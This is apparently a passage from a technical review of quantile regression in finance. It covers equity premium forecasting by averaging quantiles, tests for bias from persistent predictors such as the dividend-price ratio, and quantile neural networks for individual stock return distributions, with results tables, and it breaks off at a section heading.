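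In 2021, Meligkotsidou, Panopoulou and colleagues extended the method in *Out-of-sample equity premium prediction*. They used 12 predictors and data to 2017, which gave 212 forecasts from 1965 onwards. Instead of using one predictor per regression, they ran every regression with two predictors (66), then with three (220), and so on, and combined the forecasts within each group. Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann had done the same with mean regressions in 2013. The table shows the out-of-sample $R^2$ when the final forecast is the median across all regressions with the same number of predictors.

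| Predictors per regression | Mean regressions | Trimean, fixed weights | Three quantiles, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43% | 1.84% | 2.52% |
| 2 | 4.24% | 4.88% | 5.64% |
| 3 | 3.83% | 5.34% | 4.96% |
| 4 | 2.49% | 4.61% | 3.81% |
| 7 | −2.44% | 0.38% | −0.25% |

The fixed trimean again does worse than the mean regressions with one predictor, but it does better with two or more, and its lead grows with the number of predictors. This may be because least squares with many predictors and few quarters can fit a handful of crashes too closely, while a quantile regression at 25%, 50% or 75% is less prone to that. The study doesn't test this explanation directly.

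The 5.64% is the best of hundreds of combinations, and nobody could have known in 1965 that two predictors would work best. When the researchers chose the number of predictors in real time, separately for each quantile, the best result was 4.67%. That is still higher than the best result for mean regressions, 4.29%, which also benefits from hindsight. The advantage over mean regressions is probably real in this sample but modest. The sample is largely the same as in the 2014 study, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

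The later study estimated the value to an investor at 3.58 to 5.69 points a year. Some of this may come from better volatility forecasts, because most versions also estimated volatility from the quantiles, for example by dividing the gap between the 95% and 5% quantiles by 3.25. The highest value came from a version that used the quantiles for volatility, and the lowest from one that used the variance of the past ten years.

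### When to forecast the mean this way

Lima and Meng (2017), in *Out-of-Sample Return Predictability*, offer another reason why averaging quantiles may work. Many predictors are weak, and including them in a mean regression adds estimation error. Their method chooses the predictors for the quantiles with the LASSO, a regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero, and then averages the quantile forecasts. They report that it beat the past average and other existing models. They also argue that low quantiles are too low as forecasts of the mean and high ones too high, so the errors cancel in the average.

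The errors cancel exactly only if the weights are right. In the earlier example, the predictor's slope is −1 at every quantile level up to 0.2 and zero above that, so the slope of the mean is −0.2. The trimean uses only the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so its slope is zero and it would miss this effect. Adding lower quantiles would pick it up, but their estimates are the noisiest.

For individual stocks, the trimean can have the opposite sign from the mean. In the lognormal model with a mean excess return of 0.8% a month and a volatility of 18%, the quartiles are −12.2% and 12.0% and the median is −0.8%, so the trimean is −0.45%. The trimean would mislead a fund that holds many such stocks, just as the median would. Adding more quantiles would help only if they reached far into the upper tail.

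Quantile averaging therefore suits the market index best, with several predictors, fat tails and only mild skew. If errors are close to normal and there are few predictors, ordinary least squares is simpler and more precise. A mean regression should always be among the benchmarks, because the fixed-weight versions did worse than it whenever each regression had only one predictor.

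## Testing whether a predictor's effect is real

Researchers usually test a predictor by dividing its estimated slope by the slope's standard error. If the predictor has no effect, this t-statistic should fall outside ±1.96 in only 5% of samples. In quantile regressions of stock returns, the test gives far more false positives, for three reasons. Shocks to some predictors move with returns, which biases the slope. Volatile months come in runs, which makes the usual standard errors too small in the tails. Researchers also often test many quantile levels and focus on the ones that look significant.

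### How the dividend-price ratio biases its own slope

The dividend-price ratio is very persistent. In monthly data from 1926 to 2015, Maynard and colleagues estimated that about 99.6% of the log ratio's distance from its average remains a month later. Shocks to the ratio also have a correlation of −0.97 with returns, because a jump in the price raises that month's return and lowers the ratio.

A small example shows the bias. Suppose the market rises or falls by 10 points each month with equal chances, whatever the ratio, so the true slope is zero at every quantile level. Dividends are constant, so the log ratio moves by 10 points in the opposite direction. Two months of data allow four possible histories, and in each one the fitted line passes through both points, whichever quantile it targets.

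| Return in month 1 | Return in month 2 | Ratio before month 1 | Ratio before month 2 | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| +10 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 2 |
| −10 | +10 | 0 | +10 | 2 |
| −10 | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 |

The fitted slope averages 1 and is never negative. A low return raises the ratio, so the ratio before it is lower than the ratio before the next return. In the sample, low ratios therefore appear to precede low returns.

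The bias shrinks in longer samples, to roughly $4/n$ with $n$ months of data if the log ratio moves one for one against returns. With 600 months it is about 0.007, so a ratio 20% above normal would seem to raise next month's return by about 0.13 percentage points even if it had no effect. The standard error of the slope on such a persistent predictor also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the bias stays just as large relative to the standard error and more data does not fix the test.

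The table shows how often each test wrongly found an effect in simulations by Maynard and colleagues, as a percentage of 10,000 samples of 1,600 observations. The last two columns are for the "switching" test they propose as a remedy. The simulated returns were pure noise, their correlation with the predictor's shocks was −0.95, and the tests looked for a positive slope at the 5% level. $\phi$ is the share of the predictor's deviation that carries over from one month to the next.

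| $n(\phi-1)$ | $\phi$ | Ordinary, 10% quantile | Ordinary, median | Switching, 10% quantile | Switching, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| −5 | 0.997 | 12.3 | 14.4 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| −10 | 0.994 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| −25 | 0.984 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| −200 | 0.875 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

The 28.9% false-positive rate is for the worst case, a predictor with no tendency to return to its average. Doubling the data to 800 observations lowered the rate only to 27.0%. For the actual dividend-price ratio, $n(\phi-1)$ is about −4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.7 to 3.0, so the false-positive rate at the median is probably between 11% and 29%.

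The problem arises only when a predictor is persistent and its shocks are correlated with returns. When the correlation was −0.5, the worst rate at the median fell to 14.0%. Many other standard predictors are also persistent, but Maynard and colleagues found that shocks to these predictors have little correlation with returns, so the problem has little effect on the ordinary test.

The distortion is worst at the median only if shocks are normal. The bias in the slope is then the same at every quantile level, and the larger standard errors in the tails partly hide it. Lee (2012), in *Predictive Quantile Regression with Persistent Covariates*, found the reverse with fat-tailed shocks. With 700 observations, $\phi = 1$ and a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the ordinary test gave false positives 18.1% of the time at the 5% quantile and 11.5% at the median. With fat tails, extreme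 returns tend to coincide with extreme shocks to the predictor, which strengthens the link between the two in the tails.

### Correcting for persistence

The obvious repair is to estimate $\phi$, work out the bias and subtract it. This fails because the error in the estimate of $\phi$ is about as large as the effect that needs correcting. The switching test therefore allows for a range of values:

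1. Test whether the predictor has $\phi = 1$, and convert the result into a confidence interval for $n(\phi-1)$.
2. For each value in the interval, subtract the bias it implies from the estimated slope and compute a t-statistic.
3. Declare an effect only if every one of these t-statistics passes the critical value.
4. If the whole interval lies below about −90 (−100 when testing for a negative slope), the predictor is not persistent enough to need this. Use a t-test with standard errors that allow for errors correlated over time, and a slightly stricter critical value when testing for a positive slope.
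5. If the interval straddles the threshold, require both tests to agree.

The switching test takes only one predictor at a time. Lee's method, called IVX-QR, takes several. It replaces the predictor $x_t$ by a filtered version that is less persistent:

$$z_t = R\,z_{t-1} + (x_t - x_{t-1}), \qquad R = 1 - \frac{5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If $R$ were 1, $z_t$ would be the original predictor measured from its starting value, and it would keep all the bias. If $R$ were 0, $z_t$ would be last month's change in the predictor, which causes no bias but discards most of the information. For the 948 months from 1927 to 2005, $R$ is 0.84, so after about four months a change in the predictor has half its original weight in $z_t$. The researcher then runs an ordinary quantile regression on $z_t$ and uses a standard chi-squared test.

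In Lee's simulations (2016, *Journal of Econometrics*) with normal shocks and $\phi = 1$, the filter cut the false-positive rate at the median from 17.8% to 4.5%. With the fat-tailed shocks above, the rate at the 5% quantile fell from 18.1% to 9.8%, about twice what it should be. With the same shocks and two persistent predictors, it was 15.0%.

Maynard and colleagues describe three further tests. Fan and Lee extended IVX-QR in 2019 to returns with changing volatility, with critical values from a bootstrap, which recomputes the test on many artificial samples. Cai, Chen and Liao proposed a weighted test in 2023 that uses an extra regressor, which mixes a bounded transformation of the predictor with a simulated random series unrelated to returns. Gungor and Luger's test is exact in samples of any size, but it requires the shocks to returns to be independent with an unchanging distribution.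 Because this rules out volatility clustering, the test is hard to apply to stock returns.

The weighted test can also handle several predictors, and its false-positive rate in the outermost quantiles is slightly better than the switching test's. However, it detects fewer real effects. In one simulation with a real effect at the median, the switching test detected it in 95% of samples and the weighted test in 43%.

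### Breaches that come in runs

In the earlier example of a market with calm and volatile months, nearly all breaches of a constant 5% quantile forecast came in volatile months, and about one in ten volatile months had a breach. If each month has a 90% chance of being the same kind as the month before, the chance of a breach in the month after a breach is about 9%, not 5%.

Returns in this market are uncorrelated from month to month because the mean never changes. Breaches of a tail quantile are still correlated, but breaches of the median are not, because the median return is the same in both kinds of month.

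Fifty breaches that come in runs carry less information than 50 scattered ones. Here the clustering raises the true variance of the estimated slope on a very persistent, irrelevant predictor by about 42%, so the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of 1.19. A nominal 5% test then gives a false positive about 10% of the time, even without any bias from persistence.

The remedy is a standard error that counts the correlation. For each month, let $s_t = (\tau - I_t)\,x_t$, where $I_t$ is 1 if the next return fell below the fitted line and 0 otherwise, and $x_t$ is measured from its average. Ordinary standard errors use only $\gamma_0$, the average of $s_t^2$. The robust version adds $\gamma_j$, the average product of $s_t$ and $s_{t-j}$, with weights that fall to zero at lag $M$:

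$$\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\Bigl(1-\frac{j}{M}\Bigr)\gamma_j.$$

This sum is a noisy estimate, and conventional critical values ignore the noise. Chen and colleagues use critical values that account for it and depend on $M$. In simulations with 200 observations, where both the predictor and the errors had a monthly autocorrelation of 0.8, these values reduced false positives at the median from 11.9% to 7.7%. At the 90% quantile, false positives fell only from 18.7% to 14.1%, and with 800 observations from 10.8% to 8.9%. A tail slope that only just passes the 5% test is therefore still weak evidence.

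IVX-QR, Fan and Lee's bootstrap and the weighted test all assume that breaches are uncorrelated. This is reasonable if the fitted line uses everything that helps to forecast the quantile, including recent volatility, but not for a regression on the dividend-price ratio alone. The switching test uses robust standard errors instead, but correlated breaches can still affect it. When Maynard and colleagues simulated returns with realistic volatility clustering and a predictor with $\phi = 1$, the test's false-positive rate with 1,600 observations was 9.5% at the 10% quantile and 3.9% at the median.

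### Which valuation ratios survive

The two corrections remove most of the apparent evidence that valuation ratios forecast next month's returns. The table shows how each correction changes the results for the log dividend-price ratio at six of the nine deciles that Maynard and colleagues tested on S&P 500 excess returns.

| Quantile level | Ordinary t-statistic | Robust t-statistic | Effect in switching test? |
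|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.08 | −0.75 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 | no |
| 0.6 | 2.16 | 1.87 | no |
| 0.7 | 3.31 | 2.48 | positive |
| 0.8 | 3.95 | 2.11 | positive |
| 0.9 | 3.24 | 1.88 | no |

The log earnings-price ratio had an ordinary t-statistic of 3.12 at the 10% quantile and a robust one of 2.38. The log book-to-market ratio, which compares companies' accounting value with their market value, had ordinary t-statistics above 2 from the 70% to the 90% quantile, but none of its robust ones exceeded 1.4. Neither ratio had a significant effect at any decile in the switching test. None of the three ratios forecast the median in any of the tests.

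Maynard and colleagues read the dividend-price result as a sign that low prices make a strong recovery more likely without changing the risk of a fall. That may be right, but they ran 27 tests, nine deciles for each of three ratios, and found a significant positive slope in two. If no ratio had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly finding a positive slope, one or two such findings would be expected.

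Earlier results need the same discount. Cenesizoglu and Timmermann's 2008 findings on the upper tail, for example, rest on ordinary tests.

Lee's results for 1927 to 2005 are much more favourable. The dividend-price ratio was significant at the 5%, 10% and 20% quantiles, with p-values of 1% or less. The book-to-market ratio was significant from the 5% to the 30% quantile and at three upper levels. The Treasury bill rate and the default yield spread forecast the upper quantiles. None of the eight predictors was significant at the median. After 1952 the evidence for the valuation ratios was weaker, and the dividend-price ratio was significant only at the 60% and 70% quantiles.

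The assumption of uncorrelated breaches probably explains part of the disagreement, since the dividend-price ratio's left-tail effect in the table above disappears with robust standard errors. It cannot explain all of the disagreement, because even the ordinary t-statistics of Maynard and colleagues for the book-to-market ratio are close to zero in the lower half of the distribution. The samples end ten years apart, and Lee's filter may also matter. A filtered valuation ratio mostly reflects price changes over the past few months. Volatility is higher after prices fall, so the filtered ratio may forecast the spread of returns because it reflects recent losses, not because it measures valuation.

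Maynard and colleagues also note that, in their simulations, a predictor really does forecast the outer quantiles when volatility clusters and the predictor's shocks are correlated with returns. A test that rejects the null of no predictability in that case is correct, but it detects volatility indirectly.

### Many quantile levels at once

Someone who tests 19 quantiles, each at the 5% significance level, has a 62% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Tests at neighbouring quantiles use nearly the same data, so the true chance is lower, though still far above 5%.

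Chen and colleagues also show the opposite danger, using stock variance to predict monthly S&P 500 excess returns from 1926 to 2024. At $\tau = 0.91$ the slope is 4.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 8.98. At $\tau = 0.93$ the slope rises to 5.26, but the interval runs from −0.81 to 11.34 and includes zero. Whether a researcher reported an effect in the right tail would therefore depend on which of these two quantiles they happened to pick.

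Their remedy is a uniform confidence band, which has a 95% chance of containing the true slopes at all levels at once. They construct it as follows:

1. Estimate the slope and its robust standard error on a fine grid of quantile levels.
2. Estimate how the errors are correlated, both over time and between quantile levels.
3. Simulate thousands of sets of t-statistics with that correlation and no true effect, and record the largest absolute t-statistic in each set.
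4. Take the value that the largest one exceeds in only 5% of the sets, and use it in place of 1.96 when drawing the band around the estimated slopes.

For quantile levels from 0.05 to 0.95, this critical value is 3.72. The largest t-statistic for stock variance is 9.06, so its effect is real at some levels even after allowing for the search across them. The band is wider than the separate intervals but still narrow enough to be informative.

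Showing that slopes differ between quantile levels requires a test of the difference, because one slope can be significant and another insignificant even if the two are equal. Chen and colleagues divide each difference between neighbouring levels on the grid by its standard error, take the largest in absolute value and simulate its critical value in the same way. The statistic is 6.48, above the critical value of 4.90, so the test rejects equal slopes. In pairwise tests, the slope at the 90% quantile differs significantly from the slope at the median (5.24 against a critical value of 2.49). The slopes at 0.91 and 0.93 do not differ significantly (0.36 against 2.77), so the puzzle about the right tail came from the precision of the estimates rather than a change in the effect.

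Their test of whether the slopes ever fall as the quantile level rises gives −1.04, far from the critical value of −4.25, so it finds no significant evidence of a fall. This is compatible with the fixed-shape volatility model but doesn't prove it right. At horizons of 3, 12 and 24 months, the estimated effect of stock variance becomes weaker and less precise.

A joint test of a fixed list of quantile levels is simpler, but it becomes unreliable as the list grows. In simulations with 500 observations and strong autocorrelation, it gave false positives 11.2% of the time with five levels and 17.9% with 17. The test based on the largest t-statistic gave nearly the same results however fine the grid of levels was.

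None of this corrects persistence bias. Chen and colleagues assume the predictor returns to its average reasonably quickly, so they left out the dividend-price and earnings-price ratios.

### The unresolved difficulty

Much of the theory for persistent predictors assumes that the slope is the same at every quantile level, but researchers use quantile regression to check whether it varies. Suppose the slopes at the 5% quantile and the median are different values, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The errors around the two lines then differ by $(b_2 - b_1)\,x_t$ plus a constant. If the predictor $x_t$ is persistent, as the dividend-price ratio is, at least one of the two sets of errors must be persistent too, which violates an assumption of the usual proofs.

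The assumption does little harm when the question is whether a predictor has any effect at all, since a predictor with no effect has a slope of zero at every quantile. It matters more for the claim that a predictor moves the tails but not the median. Maynard and colleagues partly address this case by letting the slopes differ by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. In one simulation of 1,600 observations with an effect only in the tails, their test detected the effect at the 90% quantile in 98% of samples and gave a false positive at the median in 4.9%. This is reassuring when the slopes differ slightly, but neither their theory nor that of Chen and colleagues applies to a persistent predictor whose slopes differ greatly.

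### A testing checklist

1. Estimate the predictor's $\phi$ and the correlation between its shocks and returns. If the correlation is close to zero, or $n(\phi-1)$ is below about −100, persistence bias is a minor concern.
2. Otherwise use the switching test for a single predictor and IVX-QR for several. Treat IVX-QR results in the tails with caution unless recent volatility is among the predictors.
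3. Use robust standard errors at every level except perhaps the median, and discount tail results that only just pass.
4. Choose the quantile levels before looking at the results, or draw a uniform band over all of them.
5. Test the difference between slopes before saying that an effect belongs to one part of the distribution.
6. Count every test run, including those on predictors that failed.

A predictor that passes has an effect in past data, which does not guarantee better forecasts on new data.

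## Forecasting quantiles for thousands of individual stocks

Forecasters of individual US stocks get about 5,000 new returns a month, compared with one for the market index. They also have dozens of facts about each company, such as its size, debts and past returns. This is enough data to fit much larger models than a regression with one or two predictors. But individual stocks' returns are more skewed than the index's, and in a crisis nearly all stocks become volatile at once. *Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks* (Baruník, Hronec and Tobek, 2025) presents a model built to deal with these problems and tests it on four regions.

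### What changes when the target is a single stock

Models for individual stocks usually pool the data and apply one set of coefficients to every stock, so forecasts differ only because the stocks' characteristics differ. Three years of daily returns on one stock give about 750 observations, too few to estimate any quantile below about 0.14%. Baruník and colleagues train on roughly three million overlapping monthly returns from many stocks, so about 150 returns lie below even the 0.005% quantile.

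But many of those 150 returns come from the same few months, because stocks fall together in a crash. In a month like October 1987, thousands of stocks can fall below their 5% quantiles, but their returns are evidence about only one crash. Pooling therefore helps a lot in identifying which stocks are riskier than others, but much less in predicting when the whole market will become risky.

Small stocks are also much more skewed than large ones. Baruník and colleagues report results for all US stocks priced above $1 (5,136 in an average month) and for a "liquid" group (1,167) that leaves out the smallest and least traded. For all stocks, forecast monthly volatility averages 14.9% and forecast skewness averages 0.93. For liquid stocks, the averages are 10.7% and 0.21.

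### Training large models on pinball loss

With well over a hundred predictors, many of them nearly duplicates, an unrestricted quantile regression would fit noise. Penalised regression adds a charge for large coefficients:

$$\min_{a,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,t}\rho_\tau\bigl(r_{i,t+1}-a-b'x_{i,t}\bigr)+\lambda\sum_k |b_k|.$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ holds the characteristics of stock $i$ in month $t$, and a larger $\lambda$ sets more coefficients to exactly zero.

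With millions of rows, researchers usually replace the linear programme with gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps. Each return below its forecast pushes the forecast down with weight $1-\tau$, and each return above pushes it up with weight $\tau$, so the upward and downward pushes balance when the forecast is the $\tau$-quantile.

Tree models sort stock-months into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether volatility is above 12%, and use the returns in each group to forecast the quantile. A random forest combines many trees grown on random parts of the data. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to reduce the remaining pinball loss.

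A neural network passes the characteristics through layers of units, each of which applies a bent or curved function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The last layer can have one output for each quantile level, and training minimises the average pinball loss over the levels. Without the middle layers, the network is a linear quantile regression.

More flexible models don't always forecast much better. Chi and colleagues trained deep networks on pinball loss to forecast US unemployment from a large set of economic predictors. Penalties were essential, but allowing for nonlinear effects improved the forecasts only slightly.

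### The two-stage network

Baruník and colleagues give their network 176 characteristics of each stock. Of these, 153 are "anomalies", variables that earlier studies had linked to stock returns, such as past returns, company size and profitability. Another 18 are estimates of the stock's volatility, and five are averages of past returns across the market. The network forecasts 37 quantiles of the stock's return over the next 22 trading days, at levels from 0.005% to 99.995%.

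The difficulty is that market-wide volatility changes the size of every stock's return at once, while most of the characteristics only compare stocks with each other in the same month. The network therefore works in two stages:

1. Estimate each stock's volatility from its recent daily returns, and average the estimates over all stocks to get $\bar\sigma_t$.
2. Divide every stock's next return by $\bar\sigma_t$, and train the main network to forecast the quantiles of these scaled returns from the 176 characteristics.
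3. Multiply the forecasts by $\bar\sigma_t$ to restore the scale.
4. Multiply again by a correction $m_t$, which a small second network computes from 18 measures of average volatility. It is the same for every stock in a given month.

The forecast is

$$\hat Q_\tau(r_{i,t+1}) = \hat q_\tau(x_{i,t})\times\bar\sigma_t\times m_t,$$

where $\hat q_\tau$ is the quantile of the scaled return.

Suppose the 5% quantile of a stock's scaled return is −1.5. In a calm month with $\bar\sigma_t$ at 8% and $m_t$ at 1.05, the forecast is −12.6%. In a crisis with $\bar\sigma_t$ at 20% and $m_t$ at 0.85, it is −25.5%. From 1995 onwards, the correction did reduce the scale in crises, when past volatility overstates future volatility, and raise it in unusually calm periods.

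Baruník and colleagues divide by the average volatility instead of each stock's own because estimates for single stocks are noisy. They do not subtract the market's average return because the model would then have to forecast that average to add it back. They say the scaling restricts the shapes the forecast distribution can take, so the model can't, for example, concentrate probability on one particular non-zero return.

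Several methods keep the network from fitting noise. A penalty sets the weights on 100 to 150 of the inputs to zero, and training stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. The final forecast averages up to 20 networks. One layer has only four units, so all 37 quantiles depend on four numbers per stock. The skewed t-distribution of Crump and colleagues also has four parameters. The network's quantile forecasts never crossed, although training did not penalise crossing.

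Baruník and colleagues build a full distribution by treating each quantile forecast as a point on the cumulative distribution function and joining the points with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short cubic pieces. The slope of this curve is the density. Unlike a fitted t-distribution, the spline assumes no particular shape. If it produces an implausible density, they join the points with straight lines instead. This happens mostly for tiny stocks that often go days without trading, which makes a return of exactly zero quite likely.

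The method assigns all the probability beyond the outermost points to those points. Pedersen's portfolio test did the same at the 5% quantile, which hid the worst losses. Here each end point holds only about 0.01% of the probability, so the mean is almost unaffected. Kurtosis, a measure of tail thickness, is affected more. For a t-distribution with a true kurtosis of 9, the method gives 6.4, and a correction based on simulated distributions raises this to 8.3.

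### How accurate the forecasts were

Baruník and colleagues chose the network's design using US data up to 1994. They then refitted it every year on all US data since 1973 and forecast each month from 1995 to 2018. The main benchmark was a GARCH model with fat-tailed shocks, fitted to each stock's daily returns over the previous three years. The table shows the average pinball loss for US stocks in percentage points, where lower is better.

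| Model | All 37 levels | 5% | 50% | 95% | All 37 levels, liquid stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 2.659 | 1.580 | 5.558 | 2.141 | 1.899 |
| Linear quantile model | 2.592 | 1.495 | 5.522 | 2.101 | 1.874 |
| Ordinary network, two hidden layers | 2.564 | 1.470 | 5.500 | 2.062 | 1.870 |
| Two-stage network | 2.550 | 1.443 | 5.493 | 2.040 | 1.858 |

The two-stage network's average loss across all stocks was 4.1% lower than GARCH's and 1.6% lower than the linear model's. These gains are small but statistically significant. The linear model achieved about 60% of the improvement over GARCH, so most of the gain comes from pooling stocks and using more predictors, not from the network's flexibility.

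Tree models did worse than the linear model and the two-stage network. Averaged over seven quantile levels, the loss for all US stocks was 2.994 for boosted trees, 2.984 for a random forest, 2.948 for the linear model and 2.907 for the two-stage network. For liquid stocks, both tree models did worse than even GARCH.

The same networks, trained only on US data, also forecast return quantiles for stocks in Europe, Japan and the Asia-Pacific region. The two-stage network beat GARCH significantly in all three regions. Its lead over the linear model was significant across all stocks in each region, but among liquid stocks only in Europe. In Europe, an ordinary network with two hidden layers matched the two-stage network across all stocks, with a loss of 2.494.

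Better volatility forecasts could explain much of the network's improvement over GARCH, which was 8.7% at the 5% quantile, 4.7% at the 95% quantile and only 1.2% at the median. Forecasting volatility better would be expected to help more in the tails than at the median. The volatility implied by the network's quantiles was also closer to the volatility that followed, with an average error of 4.6 points for all US stocks, compared with 7.3 for GARCH. None of the benchmarks was a volatility model that pools information across stocks, so the results don't show that a separate model for each quantile is necessary.

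Baruník and colleagues tested pooling in a simulation where the true quantiles were known. They generated returns for 7,500 artificial stocks from a GARCH-type process with a common market factor and occasional jumps. At the 5% quantile, a GARCH model fitted to each stock had a root mean squared error of 5.1 points. The network's error was 5.4 points when it was trained on 100 stocks and 4.9 points when it was trained on 2,500, so it needed many stocks to beat the GARCH model. Even when returns follow a GARCH-type process, a model fitted to three years of data per stock has large errors.

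Results for US stocks from 2019 to 2023 are similar. The two-stage network's loss for all stocks was 2.730, compared with 2.783 for the linear model and 2.799 for GARCH, and both differences had t-statistics above 3. Its improvement over the ordinary network, however, was no longer significant.

### Why the rebuilt mean beats the median

Averaging a few central quantiles gives a poor forecast of the mean for skewed stocks, because it leaves out the large gains. With 37 quantile levels that reach 99.995%, the forecaster can integrate over almost the whole distribution. The table shows the out-of-sample $R^2$ for US stocks from 1995 to 2018.

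| Forecast | All stocks | Liquid stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, ordinary network trained on squared error | 0.65% | −0.68% |
| Mean rebuilt from quantiles, ordinary network | 1.00% | −0.98% |
| Median, two-stage network | 0.10% | 0.37% |
| Mean rebuilt from quantiles, two-stage network | 1.63% | 0.32% |

The median does badly for all stocks because a forecast's average squared error equals the variance of returns plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. In the lognormal model with a mean excess return of 0.8% a month, the median is 0.5 points below the mean at a volatility of 10%, 1.6 points below at 18% and 4.4 points below at 30%. Forecasting with the median therefore raises the average squared error by 0.25%, 0.8% and 2.1% of the variance. Even the best forecast explains only 1.63% of the variance, so such a loss can cancel nearly all of the gain.

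For liquid stocks, the median and the rebuilt mean are statistically indistinguishable, as expected from the small forecast skewness. The two forecasts rank these stocks almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for all stocks.

A network trained on quantiles forecasts the mean better than one trained on squared error, even though squared error targets the mean. The likely reason is noise. A few small stocks with enormous gains can strongly influence training under squared error, while pinball loss gives them much less weight. Integrating over the quantiles then includes those large gains in the mean forecast.

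Judging by the table, this explains only part of the improvement. For all stocks, switching the ordinary network from squared error to pinball loss raised the $R^2$ from 0.65% to 1.00%, and the two-stage design added another 0.63 points. For liquid stocks, the switch lowered the $R^2$, and only the two-stage design made it positive. From 2019 to 2023, the rebuilt mean still had the highest $R^2$ for all stocks, at 1.00% against 0.30% for the squared-error network and 0.20% for the median, but five years are too few to make those differences significant.

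### Portfolios sorted on one quantile

Baruník and colleagues also tested whether stocks with higher quantile forecasts later earned higher average returns. Each month they ranked US stocks by their forecasts at one quantile level, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth, with equal amounts in each stock. The Sharpe ratios in the table are annualised. For comparison, the market's monthly ratio since 1871 is 0.108, or about 0.37 annualised.

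| Quantile level | Return, % a month | Volatility of stocks bought | Volatility of stocks sold short | Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio, liquid stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 2.5% | 12.1% | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 2.37 | 2.6% | 11.7% | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 4.70 | 5.6% | 10.2% | 2.27 | 1.21 |
| 0.6 | 5.56 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 3.96 | 1.34 |
| 0.7 | 4.90 | 11.2% | 4.5% | 1.99 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 13.1% | 2.8% | 0.11 | −0.07 |

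Volatility explains most of the pattern. The stocks with the highest 1% quantiles are the least volatile, so sorting on that quantile means buying calm stocks and selling volatile ones. Sorting on the 99% quantile does the reverse. The ranking depends mainly on expected returns only near the centre of the distribution. At the 0.6 level, the stocks bought and the stocks sold are about equally volatile, so market-wide moves largely cancel out and the Sharpe ratio is highest. Sorting on the rebuilt mean did better still, with a Sharpe ratio of 4.34 for all stocks and 1.70 for liquid ones.

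Baruník and colleagues conclude that investors earn no reward for the tails alone. The US evidence supports this, since the 1.09% monthly difference at the 1% quantile has a t-statistic of only 1.52. The evidence from other markets is less clear. Among all Asia-Pacific stocks, those with the worst 1% quantiles earned 2.56% a month more than those with the best, but among liquid stocks they earned 1.68% less, and both differences are statistically significant. The smallest stocks probably drive the first result, because equal weighting gives them as much influence as the largest companies.

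The sorts don't measure how accurate the tail forecasts are. A forecast can correctly identify which stocks are likely to suffer a large loss even if those stocks earn the same average return as the rest. The network's improvement over GARCH was greatest in the lower tail, where the sorts produced little return.

These returns are before trading costs. If the strategy replaced all of its holdings every month, a cost of 2.8% for buying and later selling each stock would use up the whole 5.56% return. Buying and later selling a $2 share with a six-cent bid-ask spread costs about 3%. For liquid stocks, the return at the 0.6 level was 2.11% a month, so the break-even cost is 1.1%, but these stocks are much cheaper to trade. Short selling adds borrowing fees, and the short side contributed 2.12 percentage points of the 5.56%.

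The choice of predictors also inflates the test results. Researchers published many of the 153 anomalies after 1995, some as late as the 2010s, so an investor at the start of the test could not have known to use them. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, built strategies from a broad set of accounting signals without relying on later discoveries. The strategies still made money, but significantly less than earlier studies had reported. The years from 2019 to 2023 are a fairer test of the two-stage network because nearly all the anomalies were public by then. Its mean-based portfolio earned 4.67% a month for all stocks, down from 6.44%, and its Sharpe ratio fell from 4.34 to 2.61. The network trained on squared error had a higher Sharpe ratio over those years, 3.02.

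### Other deep and pretrained models

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Asset Pricing via the Conditional Quantile Variational Autoencoder*, also estimate the mean from quantiles, but they model why stocks move together. Their network extracts a few hidden factors from returns, and each stock's quantiles depend on these factors through sensitivities that vary with the stock's characteristics. The quantiles form a step-shaped distribution, and its mean is the return forecast. On 60 years of US data, the model's Sharpe ratios were at least 30.9% higher than those of a similar factor network without quantiles, and its out-of-sample $R^2$ was much higher.

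Two quite different designs both improved on a network trained to forecast the mean directly, which makes the benefit of quantile training more credible, although the two studies share much of their US data. Liu's 2023 paper, *Quantile machine learning and the cross-section of stock returns*, also uses quantile forecasts to predict returns. According to Baruník and colleagues, Liu derives measures such as volatility from the distances between a few chosen quantiles, whereas they integrate over the whole distribution.

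Developers train pretrained time-series models once on large collections of series from many fields. The models can then forecast a new series, often with a full distribution, after little or no further training. Besher and colleagues compared these models with other methods on a range of forecasting tasks and found that no approach was best on all of them. They list forecasting extreme events among the unsolved problems.

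Noguer i Alonso and Franklin's tests on stocks used absolute error, so they evaluate only median forecasts. The gains were tiny, consistent with the two-stage network's 1.2% improvement over GARCH at the median. Pretrained models may improve more on the tails, since volatility is predictable from past returns alone. But a model that uses only a stock's own past returns has the same limited information as GARCH and lacks the company characteristics that helped the pooled models. A useful test would compare a pretrained model's 5% and 95% quantile forecasts with those of both GARCH and a linear quantile model that includes recent volatility.

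## Checking the forecasts on new data

A single return can't show that a quantile forecast was wrong. If the forecast 5% quantile for tomorrow is −2% and the market falls 3%, the forecast may still be right, because returns should fall below it one day in twenty. Analysts therefore need hundreds of forecasts, each made only with data available at the time. They compare the average pinball loss with a benchmark's, count how often returns fell below the forecast, and check whether those days clustered together. The choice of benchmark matters most, because a model that easily beats a constant quantile may add nothing to an ordinary volatility forecast.

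### Average loss against a benchmark

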